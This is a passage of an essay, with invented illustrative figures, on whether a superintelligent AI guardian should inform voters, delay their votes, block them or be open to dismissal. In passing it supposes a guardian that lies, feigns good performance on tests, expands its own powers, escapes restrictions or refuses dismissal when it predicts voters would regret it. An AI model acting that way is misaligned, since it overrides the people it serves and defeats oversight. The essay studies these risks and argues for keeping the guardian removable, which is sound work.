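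The guardian could also keep records and spare capacity. In 2015, scientists who had lost access to their seed bank near Aleppo during the Syrian war withdrew duplicates they had stored in a Norwegian vault in the Arctic and grew new stocks. A spare copy leaves people free to choose, since they can destroy it later but could not recreate a lost original. But if the purpose of a vote is to destroy something, such as a country's secret police files, a guardian that keeps a copy has overruled the vote.

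Delay interferes more, but it ends by itself. Britain's unelected House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year but then has to give way. It can veto any bill that would extend the life of a parliament beyond five years, which is something close to Vote B.

A required second vote leaves the final decision with the people. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so voters who dislike the amendment can elect members who will reject it in the second vote.

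Blocking is the hardest response for people to reverse, and having milder options changes how often it is justified. In the table below, the loss is still 1,000. Informing people prevents 20 per cent of it on average and causes a harm of 1 if the vote was harmless. A delay followed by a second vote prevents 70 per cent and causes a harm of 20. Blocking prevents all of it and causes a harm of 200. Each entry is the expected gain over doing nothing.

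| Probability of foreclosure | Informing | Delay and second vote | Blocking | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | −13 | −188 | Informing |
| 10% | 19 | 52 | −80 | Delay and second vote |
| 30% | 59 | 196 | 160 | Delay and second vote |
| 50% | 100 | 340 | 400 | Blocking |

At a probability of 30 per cent, blocking satisfies the simple rule but is not the best response. It becomes the best response only above 37.5 per cent, more than twice the earlier break-even probability. The figures are invented, but a guardian that compares blocking only with doing nothing will generally block too often.

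### What a delay buys

A delay gives voters time to change their minds and the guardian time to learn. If 100 votes each have a 30 per cent chance of being foreclosing, a guardian that blocks them all immediately stops about 30 foreclosing votes and 70 harmless ones. If it first spends a year investigating, and the investigation identifies either kind correctly nine times out of ten, it blocks about 27 of the foreclosing votes and only 7 of the harmless ones.

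If the guardian makes the final decision itself, the expected gain per vote is 242, which is 270 from the losses it prevents, minus 14 for wrongful blocking and 14 for delaying harmless votes. In this example, that is better than blocking at once, which gains 160, or letting people vote again, which gains 196. But if every block also carries Walzer's extra loss of 100, the advantage over a second vote shrinks from 46 to 12, which is a small gain for taking the decision away from the voters.

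As in the dam example, delay is not worthwhile if the guardian would learn nothing or the chance to act would pass. A guardian could also abuse delay. If it renewed a one-year delay ten times, it would in effect block the vote for a decade without having to justify a block. The length of a delay should therefore be fixed in advance, and only the voters should be able to extend it.

### Steps too small to stop

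A society can lose its ability to change course without any single vote deciding it, as when people gradually hand over so much work to AI that they can no longer take it back. Twenty separate decisions to hand over work might each carry an independent 4 per cent chance of causing this loss. The chance that at least one of them causes it would then be 56 per cent, yet a guardian that ignored any risk below 5 per cent would allow all twenty. Blocking only the twentieth would be arbitrary, because it is no more dangerous than the first.

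The best reply is that the guardian should track the combined risk and put it to a vote. People could agree in advance to decide whether to continue once that risk passed 25 per cent, which here would happen at the eighth decision. They could also let each handover expire unless they renewed it. Both remedies use the milder responses, so a mistaken estimate would do limited harm. This matters because nobody yet knows how to measure the combined risk well.

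The guardian's own powers could grow in the same way, and Rost describes three routes. Legislatures may see it perform well and lawfully give it more to do. In a crisis it may exceed its mandate, and people may approve afterwards because the result was good. Because the boundaries between subjects are vague, it could also argue that managing one requires control of another. The remedies would be firm constitutional limits, crisis rules agreed beforehand and an independent body to settle boundary disputes. The guardian should also have to publish a count of the small steps that expand its own powers, since it already counts the small steps everyone else takes.

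### Voters who stop being careful

Voters who expect a guardian to catch their worst mistakes have less reason to study what they are voting on. Suppose a country without a guardian would pass two foreclosing measures a century, and a guardian would stop 90 per cent of such measures. Carelessness would cancel the whole benefit only if it led voters to pass ten times as many, because two of those twenty would still take effect.

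An increase that large seems unlikely. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, but later research has mostly found that such reactions cancel only part of the benefit. The greater danger is that the guardian fails or leaves, and the country then faces all twenty measures alone, with voters who are out of practice.

One reply is to let people live with the mistakes they can undo. Yudkowsky lists this as one possible response to Fred, who might learn to choose more carefully if allowed to open the empty box. A guardian that stopped only foreclosing choices would let people suffer from their own bad tax reforms and badly sited airports. It could also withdraw for agreed periods, so that courts and parliaments had to manage without it.

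Another of Tegmark's imagined systems, the "protector god", would avoid the problem by hiding so well that many people doubted it existed. But people can't remove a guardian they don't know about, so keeping voters alert doesn't justify the secrecy.

### Predictions that people cannot check

The guardian might predict that an ordinary-looking trade treaty would foreclose a country's choices, while every human expert saw nothing wrong with it. The guardian might have noticed something the experts missed, made a mistake or lied. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it. Hidden reasoning is an engineering problem, since better tools might reveal it, but the other kind is not.

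People trust experts they don't fully understand, such as central bankers, because they can judge the results. Rost doubts that this would work with a superintelligent guardian. To judge its record, people must estimate what would have happened without the guardian, and a superintelligence could influence the measures they used.

Testing would be difficult too. To be 95 per cent confident that the guardian misjudges fewer than one foreclosing vote in a hundred, people would need to see it judge about 300 without a mistake, and no country will ever hold that many. People could test it on ordinary forecasts instead, but a system with bad intentions would have good reason to do well on those. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe a similar difficulty between countries, since an aggressive state could feign restraint until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

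The most reasonable solution is to make the guardian's response depend on what people can verify. A prediction that nobody can check would justify only a warning or one fixed delay. To block a vote, the guardian would need a reason that people could confirm for themselves, for instance by reading the proposal.

This would sometimes permit a disaster that the guardian had foreseen but could not explain. Yudkowsky would probably object, since he wants even incomprehensibly distant future selves to have a strong power to say stop. But if people must obey warnings they cannot assess, they have no protection against a mistaken or dishonest guardian, and in practice it could forbid anything.

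### A guardian that nobody can dismiss

If a simple majority can dismiss the guardian, that majority can dismiss it first and then suspend elections, just as a majority might repeal an entrenchment clause before repealing the rule it protects. But if nobody can dismiss the guardian, creating it is itself a foreclosing choice, because people would permanently lose their say over an institution that could overrule any of their other decisions.

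Yudkowsky designs the system to shut down if humanity's extrapolated wishes are against it. But if people voted to dismiss the system and it predicted that they would regret this after more thought, it might stay. He also considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome before the launch and answer only yes or no. That might prevent a bad start, but it wouldn't help people who changed their minds a century later.

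Rome's early dictators were temporary guardians who held emergency powers for at most six months. Rost recalls Cincinnatus, who took office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. These dictators lived among people who expected them to step down and could punish them if they didn't. A superintelligence might not care about its reputation or fear punishment. Even with humans, the Roman safeguard eventually failed, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

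Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to destroy them. They doubt that promises would be enough, because intentions may change once overwhelming power is within reach. They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make the promise difficult or impossible to break. Similarly, designers could give a guardian no means of enforcement except courts and officials that the public controls. Removing the guardian's option of ruling by force would leave people with more options. But nobody has shown how to make such a restriction hold against a superintelligence that tries to escape it.

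If designers could solve that problem, the best answer would be to make dismissal slow but certain. The guardian's mandate would expire on a fixed date unless people renewed it. They could also end it early by voting to do so twice, with an election between the votes. The guardian could argue its case but not obstruct them. The dismissed system could stay in storage so that a later majority could bring it back. These rules would stop a short-lived majority from removing the guardian as a step toward abolishing elections, though a lasting majority could still do so.

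Kelsen would accept that result and Walzer probably would not. Accepting it seems the better risk in most cases, because a guardian that no one can dismiss would certainly end self-government to prevent a loss that might never happen. Extinction is the difficult exception, because it would be worse than living under a permanent guardian and no later majority could correct it. Someone who thought extinction likely without such a guardian could reasonably accept one, preferably with a task as narrow as the gatekeeper's.

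### The guardian's answer to the four votes

On Vote A, to dismantle the nuclear power stations, the guardian should only provide information, such as its estimate of what new stations would cost and how soon the country might want them. The chance that the vote is foreclosing is too low to justify even a delay.

For Vote C, which closes the last institutes for a technical skill and destroys their archive, the guardian should copy the archive openly and offer to keep a few specialists employed. If the skill were making nerve gas and the voters wanted to eliminate it, a copy would defeat their purpose. The guardian should then ask for a second vote and, if the voters confirmed their decision, destroy the copy.

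Vote B is the strongest case for blocking, partly because a mistake would do little harm. If the guardian wrongly insisted on an election, the country would hold one it didn't want. With a harm of 20 and a loss of 1,000, the break-even probability is about 2 per cent, and anyone can see from the wording that the real probability is far higher. The guardian should ensure the next election takes place on its normal date and leave the rest of the government's programme alone. Voters who still wanted to give up elections would first have to dismiss the guardian by the slow procedure.

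The flaw in Vote D is also visible in its text, which gives an AI system the permanent task of enforcing an unamendable constitution. The guardian should block only the permanence. It could let the country adopt the constitution and appoint the system, provided that people kept a procedure for amending the constitution and dismissing the system. The guardian's objection would deserve some suspicion, because the new system would be its rival. If people could not dismiss the guardian either, they would still have a permanent ruler after its veto.
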